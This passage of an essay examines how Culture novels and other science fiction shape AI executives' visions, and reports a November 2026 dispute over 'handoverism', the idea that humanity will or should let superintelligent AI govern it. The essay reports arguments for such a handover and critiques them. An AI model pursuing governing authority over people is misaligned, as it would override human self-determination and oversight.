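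Boucher and McAvan cite sources for several other admirers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called the Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after AI has reached human level, and has described the series as formative. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called Banks "a huge personal favourite" in connection with a planned Amazon television series, so he had a commercial reason to praise him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta picked *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. Boucher and McAvan's abstract also lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the declared readers of Banks, but the only sources they cite for him are commentators who think OpenAI's plans resemble the Culture.

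### Did the books lead them there?

In *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They Grew Up on Real* (Scientific American, 2023), the novelist Charles Stross argues that these men have mistaken cautionary tales and entertainments for a road map. He quotes a joke by the writer Alex Blechman about a company that proudly announces it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*. The joke doesn't fit the Culture very well, because Banks liked the society he had invented and meant it to be attractive, though his admirers may have missed his socialism.

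Raven asks how left-wing fans and free-market technology magnates can both admire the Culture novels. He suspects that the Culture is a liberal utopia, and that both groups are closer to the liberal centre than they like to believe. Even if he is wrong, the novels can't by themselves have given the magnates their plans, because they also appeal to socialists who want something different.

Boucher and McAvan describe the Culture novels as "ideological readymades", which AI executives can pick up when they need a vision or an excuse. On their account, the executives expect AI to bring upheaval soon and abundance later, and the Culture's Special Circumstances division, which does evil for good ends, makes the upheaval seem an acceptable way to reach the abundance. Boucher and McAvan also worry that the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everybody's behalf.

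The executives' remarks support the second worry better than the first. Hassabis praises a future in which humanity lives alongside AI, and Amodei praises the Culture's values, but neither cites the Culture's blackmailers and assassins to excuse anything. Boucher and McAvan may be right about why the books appeal to such men, but their argument depends more on interpreting the novels than on anything the men have said about Special Circumstances.

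In WNYC Studios' *The Science Fiction Origins of the Metaverse*, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore complains that technology leaders "read the books for the gadgets" and ignore the societies in them. She thinks this is why they don't read Margaret Atwood or Ursula K. Le Guin, whose books are hard to read for gadgets. Amodei is a partial exception, since he took an argument about values from Banks.

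### Forster, Herbert and the owners of the machines

Lepore developed her criticism in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, says she connects today's technology leaders with the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, science fiction and comic books. She told Kane, in *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, that people in the artificial state no longer consent to their government, and that machines govern them instead, which belong to corporations whose owners nobody elected. She accepts government computers that help count a census or pay veterans' benefits.

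Lepore's favourite among the stories she calls prescient is "The Machine Stops". In her summary, the son tries to get his mother to come out, she refuses, and everybody dies. Forster's ending is slightly less bleak, since the mother, Vashti, eventually leaves her room and people survive on the surface. The story also suits Lepore's argument less well than she suggests. She is worried about a few people having a great deal of control, as the managers do in *Player Piano*, but nobody owns Forster's Machine or, by the end, controls it.

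*Dune* is closer to her subject, which is why people still quote it. The software engineer Ian Duncan begins *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026) with Herbert's line about men who used machines to enslave others. Duncan is less afraid of a rogue superintelligence than of cheap AI-powered hacking and of a handful of companies using public fear to keep the technology from everyone else. He uses the line much as Herbert did, to direct attention from the machines to their owners. But the people in *Dune* banned thinking machines, and by the time of the novel the ban protects the Spacing Guild's monopoly. Duncan can therefore draw two warnings from the novel, one about powerful owners and one about what can happen when frightened people restrict a technology.

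Some critics hope that such stories can prevent the futures they describe. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, a review of Lepore's book, Kavenna recalls Ray Bradbury's belief that Orwell made the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* less likely by imagining it so vividly. If so, fiction too would affect what happens, but this is as hard to test as Multivac's crime forecasts, because a future that was avoided might not have happened anyway.

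### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should let machines govern. The writer Ruxandra Teslo had drawn attention to the question on 11 November with *Handing over humanity*, an attack on "handoverism", the view that humanity should entrust its future to AI. An employee of a large AI company had told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome. He saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he preferred AI rule to everybody dying. Teslo asked what part the consent of most of humanity played in this.

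Two weeks later the news site Axios published a report by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told her that some employees agree humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of the handover start from safety, and point to self-driving cars. They say that if AI can prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical.

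The argument is serious. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and automated cars would kill 4,000, letting people keep driving because they enjoy it would mean 36,000 more deaths a year. The comparison works because almost everyone wants fewer road deaths. People disagree about how to divide wealth or when to go to war, so on those questions somebody first has to choose the goal, as with Lange's planning computer.

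Some people, including Teslo's acquaintance, expect a handover without welcoming it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had published an essay on the subject, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a week before the Axios report. He told Mills that the expectation was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that they "don't always think it's good".

Rival executives had already objected, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, he also called offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their control "a terrible sales pitch". His remark is about persuading customers as well as about what is right,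 but it describes the exchange that many of the fictional societies made.

Amodei replied in a post on 25 November, which NDTV Profit printed in full, that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but said that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. The same argument, he wrote, "applies word for word against governance by AI".

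Amodei's argument is a better answer to Asimov's Susan Calvin than the one Byerley gave. Calvin defended the Machines by saying that they knew what was good for humanity, and Byerley could only call the result horrible. Under Amodei's argument, the Machines would have no right to rule even if Calvin were correct about what they knew.

Amodei distinguished governing from performing tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours automating many tasks but would limit some uses, including AI that builds its successors with little supervision. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) notes that governing and performing tasks are becoming harder to separate. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock market debut, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and each version speeds up work on the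 next. Asimov's mathematicians also regarded designing a better artificial brain as a task, and after ten rounds nobody could check the result.

### Did Amodei change his position?

Critics found earlier remarks by Amodei that seem to conflict with his reply. According to *The Straits Times*, he told *The New York Times* in February that people would really want to "turn it over" to AI where lives and safety were at stake. In "Machines of Loving Grace" he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans, a judgement derived from human values. Distributing resources is closer to governing than driving a car is. But he offered this economy as one possibility, and Mills also quotes him as saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if AI would make better decisions.

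Mills also cites an old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit and contains the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Garrison Lovely gives the whole sentence in his newsletter, Obsolete, and attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. The sentence is a question about the company's vision for a better world in 5, 10 or 15 years, with the phrase about a god in brackets and "(=infinity!?)" after the last number. It reads more like a half-joking note than a policy, though jokes can reveal people's assumptions.

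Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Being Against Handoverism*, finding Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. But Mowshowitz also thinks that none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that every alternative to a handover would be worse, except not building superintelligence.

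Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Five days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is more than a slogan, but they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the proposal's effect depends heavily on where they would set the limit.

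Lovely's objection applies to all of them. He asks whether any public would vote to build a technology meant to replace its own labour, and argues that a democratic process would have to begin with that question. The companies are still building the technology, and Amodei has said that he would welcome some kind of joint oversight by elected governments but that it would take years to arrange.

### Who mentioned a story?

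The main participants in the dispute didn't argue from fiction. Wang's post and Altman's quoted remarks don't refer to any novel or film. Amodei's reply cites "Machines of Loving Grace" for its discussion of democracy, not for its mention of *The Player of Games*. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, appealed to the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth. Musk repeated his old prediction that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". Banks described the humans aboard his starships as somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites, but nothing shows that Musk took the comparison from him.

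Commentators brought the stories into the discussion. In *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, Parekh (2026) says a handover would differ from a takeover by Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, because people would choose it.

In Obsolete, Lovely calls science fiction the "blueprint" of the people building AI and says that Musk, Amodei and Hassabis have all cited the Culture as a guiding vision. This is accurate for Musk and roughly accurate for Hassabis, but it overstates what Amodei took from one novel. Lovely describes the Culture's humans as "along for the ride", with the Minds setting its values.

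He admits that the arrangement has some appeal. If machines became much more capable than people, he writes, letting humans run things might feel like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship. He would let individuals hand particular decisions to machines, but he objects to a few technologists making that choice permanently for everyone. His comparison also supports Amodei's distinction. Docking the ship is a task that the passengers could sensibly leave to whoever does it best, while still deciding which port to sail to.
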